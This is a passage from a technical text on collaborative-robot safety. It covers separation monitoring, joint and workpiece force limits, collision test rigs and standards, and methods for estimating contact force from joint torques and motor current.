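These stops and slowdowns make production take longer. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, estimated how much longer at an electric-motor factory in South Korea, where learned controllers inserted and soldered cables with no fence around the robot. They recorded laser scans and robot motions while the robot made ten motors with workers present, then replayed the data under different rules. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table made production take 23% longer than never intervening. The increase was 11% with spheres around each robot link, sized by the separation formula and growing with the link's speed. It was 9% with the monitor they used in the factory, which slowed the robot to 70% of its normal speed when someone entered an outer zone and stopped it when someone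 entered an inner one.

The factory monitor uses a neural network to find people and objects in the laser data, and Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype rather than a certified safety system. The separation formula has terms for late detection and for small errors in a person's position, but it has no term for a person the network misses, and increasing Z_d doesn't solve that problem.

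### Limits that protect the robot

An arm can damage itself without touching anything. Its controller therefore needs limits on the joints and motors as well.

| Limit | Damage it prevents |
|---|---|
| Joint position | The joint hits its end stop or strains the cables running through it |
| Joint speed | Bearings and gears wear, and the arm overruns its planned stopping distance |
| Joint torque | Gear teeth crack or a shaft twists |
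| Motor temperature | Insulation on the windings breaks down and magnets weaken |
| Clearance between links | The arm or its tool strikes another part of the arm |
| Payload | The motors or brakes cannot hold or stop the load as planned |

Some of these limits depend on each other. A joint turning at 2 rad/s that can decelerate at 10 rad/s² needs 0.2 rad, or about 11 degrees, to stop. Its controller has to start braking at least that far before the end stop, so it has to check the joint's speed as well as its angle.

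A motor's windings produce heat roughly in proportion to the square of the torque, so running at 1.4 times the usual torque about doubles the heating. Because heat builds up over time, an arm can stay below its torque limit at every instant and still overheat after ten minutes of pressing on a stiff part. Testing a learned controller only in short trials may never reveal this fault.

Self-collision needs a separate check because the forearm can hit the base while every joint is within its range. The software calculates the distance between the links from the joint angles. The model must also include the tool's size, or a long screwdriver can strike the arm even though the software calculates a gap.

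ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers these hazards in separate clauses, including ones on speed monitoring, payload settings, temperature, stopping time and stopping distance. It lists mechanical stops and software as separate ways to limit motion. A mechanical stop still works if the software fails, but an engineer can't easily move it for each new task.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey, calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots. The calculation uses a top tool speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms, a stopping distance of 50 mm and a position error of 0.05 mm. It leaves out the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position.

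That distance is too short for an arm moving at 5 m/s. Braking evenly to a standstill in 100 ms takes 250 mm, and stopping within 50 mm would require a deceleration of about 25 times gravity. Using 250 mm in the formula gives about 0.44 m. The 4 ms also covers only two cycles of the robot's control loop. If a camera system needs another 100 ms to find the person, the distance grows by another 0.66 m. A stopping distance is useful only if the engineer knows the speed, load and posture it applies to.

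### Limits for tools and workpieces

A part may withstand a large force in one direction and very little in another. For example, a gripper might hold a straight copper wire, 1 mm thick, 30 mm from its tip. If the tip is free to slide sideways, pushing along the wire buckles it at about 16 N, by the standard elastic formula. A sideways push of only 1 N at the tip produces a bending stress of about 300 MPa at the gripper, several times the stress that permanently bends soft copper. Engineers therefore set separate limits for axial force, which acts along the part, and lateral force, which acts across it. Drill bits and screws also need a torque limit, because twisting can snap a bit or strip a thread even when the forces are low.

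Friction adds a limit on the ratio between two forces. A contact holds without slipping as long as

F_t ≤ μ·F_n

where F_n is the force pressing the surfaces together, F_t is the force along them and μ is the coefficient of friction. Drawn in three dimensions, the permitted forces form a cone around the direction of F_n, called the friction cone. For a gripper, this sets a minimum squeeze as well as a maximum. Two fingers with μ = 0.4 must each squeeze with at least 12.5 N to push a part into a hole with 10 N, ignoring the part's weight.

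Speed matters too, because an arm carries kinetic energy into every contact. The example arm's 0.125 J produced a peak force of about 137 N on a pinned hand. A metal fixture may be far stiffer, and with a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, the same impact would peak at 500 N. To stay below 50 N, the arm would have to approach slower than 0.025 m/s, which is a tenth of its original speed and a hundredth of the energy.

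Energy limits can also protect people. An arm at 70% speed could still hit someone in the outer zone, so Kim and colleagues checked their robot against energy thresholds from SARA, a published framework for safe work alongside robots. The robot's peak kinetic energy was 0.295 J, which is below the thresholds for the hand (0.49 J) and chest (1.60 J) but 2.7 times the threshold for the face (0.11 J).

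Kim and colleagues left the head out of their assessment because the robot works below 1.2 m, under average head height. But DGUV's list of situations includes a worker leaning over the table to watch, which would bring their face into range. Kim and colleagues suggest slowing the arm. Since energy grows with the square of speed, a speed of about 43% instead of 70% would meet the threshold for the face.

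A limit on kinetic energy at impact does not cover the energy that the motors add afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe limiting this energy with an energy tank, a fixed budget in the software from which the controller deducts the work it does on its surroundings. With a budget of 0.5 J, the robot could push with 10 N over 5 cm before using it up. The tank stops a controller from pushing harder and harder because of a delay or an unexpectedly soft surface. A force limit is still needed, because pushing with 500 N over 1 mm also uses only 0.5 J.

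### Finding a limit for a part

The most direct way to find a force limit is to load samples until they fail. The engineer has to decide what counts as failure, since a cable's insulation may tear long before the cable snaps. If the engineer breaks 59 randomly chosen parts and notes the weakest, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all such parts are stronger. With ten samples, the confidence is only 40%. Even with 59, up to one part in twenty might be weaker than the weakest sample, so the working limit should be lower than the load that broke that sample.

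A proof test gives less information but leaves the part intact. In the motor factory, workers hung 2.5 kg from the soldered cables for a minute and then looked for cracks or loose joints. A pass shows that a joint can bear about 25 N in tension, but not how much more it could take or how hard a robot may push on the cable while inserting it.

When samples are expensive, engineers can calculate a limit from material data. Its accuracy depends on how well the calculation matches the real situation. For example, if the gripper holds the copper wire 60 mm from the wire's tip instead of 30 mm, the buckling force drops from about 16 N to about 4 N. A calculated limit therefore needs a safety margin, and engineers should preferably break a few samples to check it.

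Researchers can also derive a force limit from a robot's own successful trials by recording the peak force in each trial and setting the limit near the top of the range, for instance at the 99th percentile. This is convenient, but the limit reflects the force the robot normally applies rather than the force the part can withstand. If the peaks reach 8 N, the part might break at 9 N or at 90 N. The method would also give a rough controller a higher limit than a gentle one.

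Some trials that count as successes may include damage. In two of 324 insertions in the motor factory, the cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, and the robot kept pushing until the cable bent and snapped into the hole. The vibrating cable was fully inserted for a moment, which triggered the success detector, but it settled only partly inserted. If Kim and colleagues had set a force limit from the trials that the detector marked as successful, their data would have included both of these insertions. A limit set this way is useful as an alarm for unusual behaviour, but it can protect a part only after someone compares it with the force that damages the part.

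### When limits conflict

A set of constraints is infeasible if no command can satisfy all of them and still complete the task. Suppose the part in the gripper can bear a squeeze of only 8 N from each finger. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.4, the fingers can push with at most 6.4 N before the part slips. If the insertion needs 10 N, no controller can complete it within the squeeze limit, however well trained. Rubber pads that raise μ to 0.8 would allow 12.8 N, and a bevelled hole might reduce the force needed.

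Separation limits can conflict with a task in the same way. A robot that must not move within 0.46 m of a person cannot hand that person a screwdriver. The engineer has to either have the robot stop and the worker come to it, or switch to power and force limiting for the handover.

Targets inside the controller can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that a position target and a force target oppose each other once the robot touches something stiff. If the target position is 2 mm inside a metal block, the robot cannot both keep approaching that position and keep the force low.

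When a task can't be done within a limit, what happens in a test depends on whether anything enforces that limit. If the controller backs off whenever the force gets too high, the robot keeps retrying until time runs out. Kim and colleagues placed a load cell under the motor to detect stuck cables. When the load was too high, the robot pulled the cable back by 2.5 to 4 mm and retried. After the factory run, they added a monitoring system with a time limit. If a cable is too thick for the hole, the attempt times out, and the robot discards the cable and takes another. Attempts also time out in situations unlike anything in the controller's training, so a time-out alone does not prove that the task was impossible.

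Without enforcement, the robot may finish the task and break the limit almost every time, as in He and Deng's simulated insertions with a 5.5 N limit. Either the task needs more than 5.5 N or the controller never learned to do it more gently. An engineer can find out which by aligning the peg well and pushing it in slowly with a force gauge. If even the gentlest insertion takes 6 N, more training will not help, but if it takes 3 N, the problem is the controller.

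Once the conflict is confirmed, someone has to change the part, the tool or the task, or show with new measurements that the limit was too strict. Raising a workpiece limit may result in a few broken cables, but raising a limit that protects people just to make a task feasible would defeat its purpose. If nothing else can change, the robot should not do that task near people.

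## Measuring peak force and pressure on a test rig

After setting a force limit, an engineer still has to check whether the robot stays within it, and calculation alone is unreliable. The research paper *ISO/TS 15066* compared forces calculated from the specification with measurements on several robots. In two situations the estimate was adequate. For the UR10e and TM5 arms, the measured force in the central test position was more than 100 N higher than the estimate, a large error when the limit for the hand is 140 N. So before people work beside a robot, someone tests it by having it hit an instrument that gives way roughly as flesh does.

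The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built an early test rig. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes the prototype, which reproduced the stiffness of different body regions and measured static and dynamic collision forces. ISO published its contact limits in 2016 without explaining how to measure forces and pressures against them. The Robotic Industries Association, a US trade body, provided methods for the US in *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018), also called RIA TR R15.806. The EU research project COVR wrote step-by-step test protocols.

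ISO's *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) grew out of the COVR work. Roland Behrens, who led the working group, says in Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions* that the earlier national rules left many points open and partly contradicted each other. Test institutes now use the ISO methods. Specialists at the Danish Technological Institute test the robot, tool and workpiece together, according to its *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*. The reason, according to RIA, is that a force-limited robot is only one component of an application, so nobody should consider it safe "out of the box".

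### The measuring device

ISO and RIA call the instrument a pressure-force measurement device, or PFMD. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) describes the usual design. The robot strikes a plate mounted on guides that let it move in only one direction. A spring sits behind the plate, and a load cell behind the spring turns force into an electrical signal. A rubber pad covers the front of the plate, and a thin pressure-sensitive film lies on the pad. The pad and spring together simulate a body region, so the tester changes them to suit the region being tested.

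The table lists some of the combinations that COVR took from DGUV. The last column shows the mass-and-spring model's results for the example arm (4 kg at 0.25 m/s), ignoring the pad and any push from the motors.

| Body region | Pad hardness and thickness | Spring | Calculated peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 70 Shore A, 7 mm | 150 N/mm | 194 N |
| Hand and fingers | 70 Shore A, 7 mm | 75 N/mm | 137 N |
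| Forearm and wrist | 70 Shore A, 7 mm | 40 N/mm | 100 N |
| Chest | 70 Shore A, 7 mm | 25 N/mm | 79 N |
| Upper arm and elbow | 30 Shore A, 14 mm | 30 N/mm | 87 N |
| Belly | 10 Shore A, 21 mm | 10 N/mm | 50 N |

By this calculation, the same blow gives a reading almost four times as high on the hardest spring as on the softest. However, DGUV reports that in practice changing the spring altered the measured force only slightly. Its 2017 guide therefore lets testers use the 75 N/mm spring for the whole body, provided the robot cannot reach the head or neck. The calculation and DGUV's experience are compatible if most of those tests involved clamping. The lasting force on a clamped hand depends on how hard the motors push, and the spring's stiffness affects only how far it compresses. Stiffness matters much more in a fast impact.

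COVR requires a load cell that covers at least the highest force limit in the test, and recommends three times that range. The cell's linearity error must be below 2%, and preferably below 0.5%. The recorder must take at least 1,000 samples a second, though COVR recommends 10,000. The lower rate is enough for the example arm, because the force on a pinned hand takes about 11 ms to reach its peak and the sample nearest the peak is within about 0.2% of it.

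Software then applies a low-pass filter to remove fast vibrations. COVR sets the cut-off at 200 Hz and DGUV at 100 Hz. Neither filter changes an 11 ms rise much, but the 100 Hz filter would flatten a spike of one or two milliseconds more than the 200 Hz filter would. Two laboratories could therefore report different peaks from the same hard, short blow. Readers can compare two peak forces only if both reports give the sampling rate and filter.

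A load cell may also show a few newtons when nothing touches it. COVR corrects for this by subtracting the average of one second of signal recorded before contact. Some commercial devices do not record this earlier signal. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) used one of these, the CBSF-75-Basic. It measures forces up to 500 N with a certified error of up to 3 N, but starts recording only when the force reaches 20 N.

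The two main types of pressure sensor are peak-pressure films and electronic arrays. A film gives a single image of the highest pressure at each point across the contact area, while an array measures how the pressure in many small cells changes over time. For testing grippers, COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) specifies at least 4 cells per square centimetre and recommends 16. It also specifies a range of at least 500 N/cm² and an error below 20%, or ideally 750 N/cm² and below 10%. The pressure measurement in a test is therefore much less precise than the force measurement.

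COVR's instructions on the size of the film are inconsistent. One note in its free-impact protocol specifies a film that covers 30 to 90% of the expected contact area, while another requires the film to cover that area completely. The first note was probably meant to say that the contact area should cover 30 to 90% of the film, because a film smaller than the contact area could miss the highest pressure.

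### Choosing the contacts and running the test

The test plan has a row for each contact in the risk assessment, listing the robot, tool, workpiece, pose, speed, body part and point of contact. COVR treats every change of tool or workpiece as a separate test, so three contacts with two tools and four workpieces make 24 tests, each of which must be run three times. COVR's free-impact protocol therefore lets the tester focus on the most dangerous and most likely contacts, and recommends noting why the others were left out.

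For each contact, the tester looks for the worst combination of conditions the application allows, usually the pose with the largest effective mass, the highest speed on that stretch of the path, the heaviest workpiece and the sharpest edge that could hit someone. Adding a 2 kg workpiece to the example arm raises the calculated peak force on a pinned hand from 137 to 168 N. The worst values may not all occur together. If the arm moves fastest while its gripper is empty, the tester may have to measure both the fast, light contact and the slow, heavy one.

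During the test, the robot must run with the final programme, tools and safety settings it will use at work. Under COVR, the tester switches the robot on an hour beforehand so that it warms up, and disables any protective measure that is not safety-rated. If the robot has no safety function that limits the contact, the tester must run it at its maximum speed, even if the job never needs that speed. Any later change to the programme requires a new test. This rule is hard to apply to a learned controller, because it has no fixed sequence of movements, which complicates any decision to run one near people.

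The device also needs a rigid mount. COVR requires a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring in the tests, or at least 1,500 N/mm for the hand spring. In the mass-and-spring model, a support that only just meets this requirement lowers the peak force by about 2%. A support only three times as stiff as the spring would lower it by 13%, so a robot that should fail could pass if the tester bolted the device to a flimsy table.

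The tester then moves the robot slowly to the contact point and places the device so that the robot will hit the plate at a right angle. The robot then moves back along its path far enough to reach full speed before contact. COVR suggests measuring only the force at first. If the force exceeds the limit, the application has failed and the tester does not need to use the film. If the force is well below the limit, the tester adds the film and makes three runs. The highest of the three results determines whether the robot passes.

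If the measuring device does not fit into a gap where a hand could get caught, COVR allows a test at another point on the path where the robot has a similar speed and pose. If there is no such point, the robot has to move slowly enough at the gap for a person to avoid it easily.

### Reading a force curve

Suppose the device stands in for a hand resting on a bench. The example arm hits it at 0.25 m/s, and its motors keep pushing with 50 N. Within 14 ms, the force climbs to the 196 N calculated earlier for this case. The arm may then bounce or vibrate briefly, and the force settles at the motors' 50 N.

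COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) divides such a curve 0.5 seconds after first contact. The highest force before that point counts as transient and the highest force after it as quasi-static. Here the contact passes both limits for the hand, since the transient force of 196 N is below 280 N and the quasi-static force of 50 N is below 140 N.

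The half-second dividing line can decide whether a contact passes. If the robot released the hand more slowly and the force was still 150 N after half a second, the contact would fail even though the peak was well within the transient limit. If the force is still oscillating at that point, under COVR the tester uses the highest later peak rather than the average. At low speeds the curve may have no clear first peak because the force rises in a nearly straight line.

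The area under the curve is the impulse, measured in newton-seconds. Comparing it with the arm's momentum shows how much of the impulse came from the arm's motion and how much from its motors. By the 196 N peak, the device has absorbed about 1.7 N·s, of which the arm's momentum supplied 1 N·s and the motors supplied the rest. Over the first half second, the total is 26 N·s, of which the motors supplied 25. Making the arm lighter or slower would reduce the peak but would hardly change the load over that half second. Impulse helps the engineer find the cause of a high reading, but it does not affect whether the robot passes, because the contact limits do not include it.

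### When the body part could move away

A fixed measuring device suits tests of a clamped hand but overestimates the force on a hand that is free to move. For a free hand, ISO lets testers either use a device whose measuring unit can move or convert the reading from a fixed device.

For the soft-skin experiments, researchers put the measuring device on a sliding frame, with a total moving mass of 5.3 kg. They measured the slide's friction and tried to keep it low, since friction adds to the force on the device. A rig like this shows the recoil directly, but its moving mass has to match that of the body part. The 5.3 kg used here is far more than the 0.6 kg assumed for a hand in the earlier calculations. DGUV fixes the device in place even for free impacts, because it considers the results easier to reproduce.

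COVR converts the fixed reading by multiplying it by a reduction factor:

R = √( m_H / (m_H + m_R) ), where m_R = (2/π) · T · F / v

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part, F the peak force on the fixed device, T the time from first contact to that peak, and v the robot's speed on impact. The second expression estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, from the force curve. If the force rises like the first quarter of a sine wave, the area under the curve up to the peak is (2/π)·T·F. This area is the impulse that stops the robot, so it equals the robot's momentum on impact, m_R·v. The factor R comes from the mass-and-spring model, in which the peak force on a free body part is the peak on a fixed one multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the reduced mass to the robot's mass.

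If the example arm's motors did not push, the device would record 137 N after 11.5 ms, and the formula would give the correct mass of 4 kg. COVR assigns the hand an effective mass of 5 kg, which gives a factor of 0.75 and a converted force of 102 N. With a 0.6 kg hand, the factor would be 0.36 and the force only 49 N. COVR's heavier hand is therefore more cautious, but the choice of hand mass roughly doubles the converted force, a far larger effect than any error in the load cell.

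COVR also tells testers to round the factor to one decimal place, although its worked example uses two. Rounding 0.745 to 0.7 would lower the example's result from 102 to 96 N, which could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

In the worked example, three runs at 0.5 m/s give peaks of 313, 301 and 330 N for a body part with an effective mass of 50 kg, which convert to 185, 187 and 191 N. The converted values are closer together because a run with a higher, later peak also gives a higher estimate of the robot's mass, and therefore a smaller conversion factor. The third run had the highest measured pressure, 61 N/cm², but the second had the highest pressure after conversion, 37 N/cm², so testers have to convert all three runs before picking the maximum.

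The example's figures illustrate the arithmetic rather than a typical impact. At 0.5 m/s, a smooth rise in force lasting 0.23 s would compress the spring by about 7 cm, but 313 N compresses even COVR's soft belly spring by only about 3 cm.

The formula also assumes that the robot's motors aren't pushing during contact. If they push with a constant 50 N, they contribute part of the measured impulse, and the formula estimates the arm's mass at 7 kg instead of 4 kg. The converted peak for a free 5 kg hand is then 126 N, about 5% below the value the model gives for the free contact. According to DGUV, readings from IFA's own instrument can instead be adjusted for body part, posture and collision speed, using functions derived from tests on volunteers.

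Neither method covers a person's own movement, which RIA explicitly excludes from its tests. If someone reaches towards the example arm at 1 m/s, the closing speed is 1.25 m/s, five times the robot's speed. For the 0.6 kg hand, this raises the modelled peak force from 49 N to 247 N, close to the transient limit of 280 N.

### How an edge turns a pass into a fail

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that a gripper, tool or sharp workpiece can add an edge to even a rounded arm. The table uses the clamped-hand case from the force curve and compares two contact areas, assuming the force is spread evenly over each.

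| | Flat pad, 10 cm² | Bracket edge, 0.4 cm² | Limit for the back of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 196 N | 196 N | 280 N |
| Peak pressure | 20 N/cm² | 490 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² |
| Settled force | 50 N | 50 N | 140 N |
| Settled pressure | 5 N/cm² | 125 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² |

The pressure at the edge exceeds the transient limit by more than a quarter, but a tester who used only the load cell would have approved the edge.

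A coarse pressure sensor can cause the same error. Suppose the edge touches a strip 20 mm long and 2 mm wide, which falls within one row of cells. With 4 cells per square centimetre, COVR's minimum resolution for grippers, each cell is 5 mm across and averages the pressure over its whole area. The array shows 196 N/cm², and the contact passes the transient limit. With 16 cells per square centimetre, the resolution COVR recommends, the array shows 392 N/cm² and the contact narrowly fails. Smoothing the pressure image to remove noise can lower the measured peak further.

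A peak-pressure film records the highest pressure but not when it occurred. Under COVR, the tester therefore compares that pressure with both the transient and the quasi-static limits in a clamping test. The bracket's peak would then have to stay below the quasi-static limit of 190 N/cm², rather than the transient limit of 380 N/cm².

The type of sensor affects how the engineer can fix the problem. With a sensor that records pressure over time, slowing the arm from 0.25 to about 0.16 m/s would bring the bracket just under the transient limit. With a peak film, slowing the arm would not be enough. In the model, a sudden 50 N push compresses the spring to a peak of 100 N even at zero impact speed, and 100 N on 0.4 cm² is 250 N/cm². The engineer would also have to lower the motor force, or else round the edge until the contact area is at least 1.03 cm². With the time-resolved sensor, 0.52 cm²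 would be enough at the original speed. The engineer would have to repeat the whole test after any of these changes, because a new speed or shape also changes the curve.

### How far to trust the result

The electronics cause only a small part of the error. DGUV's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation* describes experiments in which IFA used an electromagnetic actuator and a pendulum to put identical loads on devices from different makers. The readings generally differed by 5 to 10%, more than the electrical uncertainty the makers stated. Differences in the stiffness of the springs and pads explain part of this. The mass of the plate and other moving parts also affects how the device vibrates, an effect missing from earlier literature. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) compared three devices and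 found an average difference of 5% in peak force, and one configuration began to oscillate.

A contact that measures 135 N on one device might measure nearly 149 N on another, which is above the 140 N limit. COVR's pass rule only compares the highest reading with the limit, with no allowance for this difference between devices. An engineer would be wise to treat any reading within about 10% of a limit as inconclusive.

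Imitating flesh is harder than measuring force. According to DGUV, a joint project by IFA and Fraunhofer IFF tested volunteers and arrived at a stiffness of 21 N/mm for the forearm muscle, about half the 40 N/mm in the usual table. In the model, a 40 N/mm spring would give a peak force 38% too high. The project recommends a 25 N/mm spring with the standard pad instead. To reduce the number of tests, it also grouped 29 points on the body into five sets of springs and pads, from 10 to 150 N/mm, and accepted errors of up to 25%. If the 25% refers to stiffness, it would change the peak force by roughly 12%.

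Many firms use only the two hardest springs because changing springs is awkward. DGUV warns that this can lead to robot settings that load people more than the limits allow. The warning is surprising, since a harder spring should raise the measured force and make the test stricter. One possible explanation is that the robot's collision detection responds sooner to a hard surface, so the arm stops earlier on the rig than it would against a soft belly.

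The largest scatter can come from the contact itself. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average force of 98 ± 44 N over 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s. It attributes the spread to how centrally the robot hit the device and exactly when the stop command took effect. The device had extra foam on it, and the paper estimates that the force without the foam would have been about 20% higher, at 117 ± 53 N.

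They consider the result safe under the 140 N limit, but individual impacts can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. If the ± figure is a standard deviation and the forces follow a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded 140 N, and about one in three would have done so without the foam. Even at one in three, three runs would all stay below the limit 30% of the time. Three repeats are enough for a robot that hits the same spot in the same way each time, but they can easily miss a violation when the forces vary this much.

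Differences between laboratories add to this, though it is less clear by how much. In *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) had laboratories repeat the same test under slightly different conditions, because companies testing their own robots still lacked a clear procedure. In *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021) proposed three rounds of comparison tests and tried them in a case study. Both studies predate ISO/PAS 5672, so they cannot show how closely laboratories agree now that they can follow the same written method.

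## Measuring contact force on the robot and in simulation

A test rig measures one planned contact at a time. Researchers studying learned controllers run hundreds of trials with unplanned contacts, so they take the force from sensors on the robot or from a simulator. The figures they report as contact force can therefore come from very different sources.

Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) obtained contact forces in two ways in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They trained a network that adjusts a robot's joint targets when the robot touches something, so that it presses less hard. For an arm inserting a peg, they estimated the force from its motor currents. Their box-lifting humanoid had no force or torque sensors, so they replayed its movements in a simulator and reported the simulated force on its palms. In *ForceWAM*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their controller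 readings from a force sensor at the end of the arm. The forces He and Deng report for the tilted-hole task come entirely from simulation.

### What each sensor can miss

| Sensor | Position | Contacts it misses | What limits its speed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist force-torque sensor | Between arm and tool | Contacts with the arm itself | Vibration of the tool on the sensor | Weight and inertia of the tool |
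| Joint-torque sensors | In each joint, after the gears | Forces that do not turn a joint | Flexible joints and the estimation software | Errors in the model of the arm |
| Motor current | In the motor drives | The same, plus light contacts hidden by friction | The same, plus the gears | Gear friction |
| Fingertip sensors | On the finger pads | Contacts anywhere else | The soft cover | Slow recovery of the soft material, overload |
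| Robot skin | Over the links | Contacts in gaps and on uncovered tools | Reading many cells in turn | Differences between cells |

A wrist sensor measures the force that passes through the wrist, which can differ from the force at the contact. Suppose the example arm's effective mass of 4 kg includes a 1 kg gripper beyond the sensor. When the gripper hits a pinned hand with 137 N, that force slows all 4 kg, but the sensor reads only the part that slows the 3 kg behind it, about 103 N. The gripper's weight adds another error, since turning the gripper upside down changes the reading by about 20 N even without contact. Software can correct both errors given the gripper's mass and acceleration.

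Cost often decides which sensor a laboratory uses. *FACTR 2* (2026) reports that adding a force sensor to the end of a cheap arm sometimes costs more than the arm itself. Soft capacitive and magnetic sensors are cheaper, but their materials cannot withstand the larger forces that often occur at the end of the arm. Most arms can measure motor current without extra hardware.

Sensors can also complement each other. In *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), the software treats a finger as touching an object if either the joint torques or a tactile sensor indicates contact. This reduces missed contacts, but the yes-or-no signal doesn't measure peak force.

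### From joint torques to a contact force

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, a survey of how robots detect and measure collisions with their own sensors, describe how to calculate a contact force from joint torques. The calculation starts with a dynamic model of the arm:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_F = τ_m + τ_ext

Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their speeds and q̈ for their accelerations. M describes the arm's inertia, C the centrifugal and related effects of its motion, g the weight of the links and τ_F the friction. The motors supply the torque τ_m, which is roughly proportional to their current, and a contact adds the torque τ_ext.

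The left side is the torque that the measured motion requires. Subtracting what the motors supplied leaves the residual, an estimate of the torque that came from outside:

τ_ext = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_F − τ_m

Suppose the arm is still and one joint needs 20 N·m to hold up the forearm, but its motor supplies 26 N·m. The residual is −6 N·m, so something is pushing against the arm. If the contact is 0.6 m from the joint and the force acts at a right angle to the forearm, the force is 10 N.

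For a moving arm, the formula also needs the acceleration, which most robots do not measure. Calculating it from joint angles amplifies small errors in the angles. At 1,000 readings a second, an error of a thousandth of a degree in one reading changes the calculated acceleration by about 35 rad/s². For a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², this error would look like a contact torque of about 35 N·m.

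The momentum observer avoids this problem by using the arm's momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which depends only on angles and speeds. The software predicts how the momentum should change under the known torques. It then multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted momentum by a gain K:

r = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ_m + C(q, q̇)ᵀq̇ − g(q) + r) dt ]

This version assumes that friction is negligible or that the software has already subtracted it. If the model is exact, the formula reduces to

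ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

The residual r then follows the contact torque with a lag. After a sudden push, it reaches 63% of the true value in 1/K seconds.

The last step converts joint torques into a force at the contact. It uses the contact Jacobian J_c, a matrix that relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. Its transpose turns a contact force F into joint torques, so the software inverts that relation:

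τ_ext = J_cᵀF, and therefore F ≈ (J_cᵀ)^# r

The symbol # marks a pseudo-inverse, which gives a best fit when an exact inverse does not exist. The Jacobian depends on where the contact is, so in the forearm example the same 6 N·m would correspond to a force of 20 N if the contact were 0.3 m from the joint instead of 0.6 m.

The software has to locate the contact point after an unexpected collision, whereas in a task such as insertion it can treat the tool as the contact point. A force on one link produces no torque in the joints beyond it, so the last joint with a clear residual identifies the link. If the residuals fully determine the force, the software can calculate the force's line of action and find where that line meets the robot's surface. Haddadin and colleagues tested this by placing a 1 kg weight at six positions on a stationary arm, and the estimated positions were off by 4 to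 12 mm.

This method misses some forces. If an arm is stretched out straight and pushes a wall along its own length, the structure carries the force and almost none of it produces torque at the joints. Contacts near the base affect too few joints to determine the force fully. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a limb with two joints making contact in a plane. The contact has three unknowns, two for the force and one for its position, but the limb supplies only two torque readings, so many different contacts would produce the same readings. Joint torques alone also cannot separate several contacts that occur at once. A skin that locates the contact supplies the missing position, but the method still cannot measure a force that produces no joint torque.

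### Friction, model error and delay

Friction in the gears between the motor and the link limits how accurately contact force can be estimated from motor current. If the joint in the forearm example has up to 2 N·m of static friction, which can act in either direction, the contact torque could be anywhere from 4 to 8 N·m and the force from 6.7 to 13.3 N, even if the current is measured perfectly. Friction also changes with temperature, load and time, so a single calibration does not correct for it. Torque sensors mounted on the link side of the gears avoid most of this error.

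Errors in the model affect both methods. A wrong payload mass looks like a constant contact, and cables pulling on the arm can look like a person leaning on it. Haddadin and colleagues assumed torque-sensor noise of ±0.3 N·m for the arm they studied, equivalent to only 0.5 N at a distance of 0.6 m. But to avoid false alarms, they set collision thresholds at 5% of each joint's maximum torque, which was 9 N·m at the two strongest joints, or 15 N at the same distance. Joints further along the arm had lower thresholds and might detect a lighter contact.

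In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control*, Chen, Pan and Toker (2026) moved a robot arm in a circle without letting it touch anything, so a conventional momentum observer should have estimated zero contact force. The observer worked well in simulation, but on the real arm its output varied strongly with posture. They concluded that it cannot reliably replace a force sensor, and trained a neural network to correct its errors.

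*FACTR 2* uses learning differently. A network learns to predict motor torque from about ten minutes of motion without contact. During a task, the software subtracts this prediction from the torque calculated from the motor current and takes the remainder as the contact torque. The paper reports that this estimate closely matches the joint-torque signal of a Franka arm, a more expensive robot with built-in sensors. However, the reference during contact was the Franka's own estimate of external torque, so the comparison doesn't account for errors in that estimate. On the cheaper Piper arm, which has no such sensors, the team could check the error only in free motion. Twenty people also used the estimates as force feedback while controlling an arm remotely, but this tested whether the feedback helps an operator rather than how accurately the method captures peak contact torque.

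A controller can also work well with a force signal that would record an impact poorly. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) estimates contact forces from motor current or voltage and reports that the estimates are accurate enough for a robot to yield smoothly. The humanoid study *FORGE* (2026) estimates only the slowly changing part of the force.

Delay is the main obstacle to measuring an impact this way. Raising the gain K makes the momentum observer faster but lets through more noise. In simulated head impacts under ideal conditions, Haddadin and colleagues found that near-immediate detection needed a gain of at least 500 per second. On their real arms, practical gains were between 25 and 75 per second, giving lags of 40 to 13 ms.

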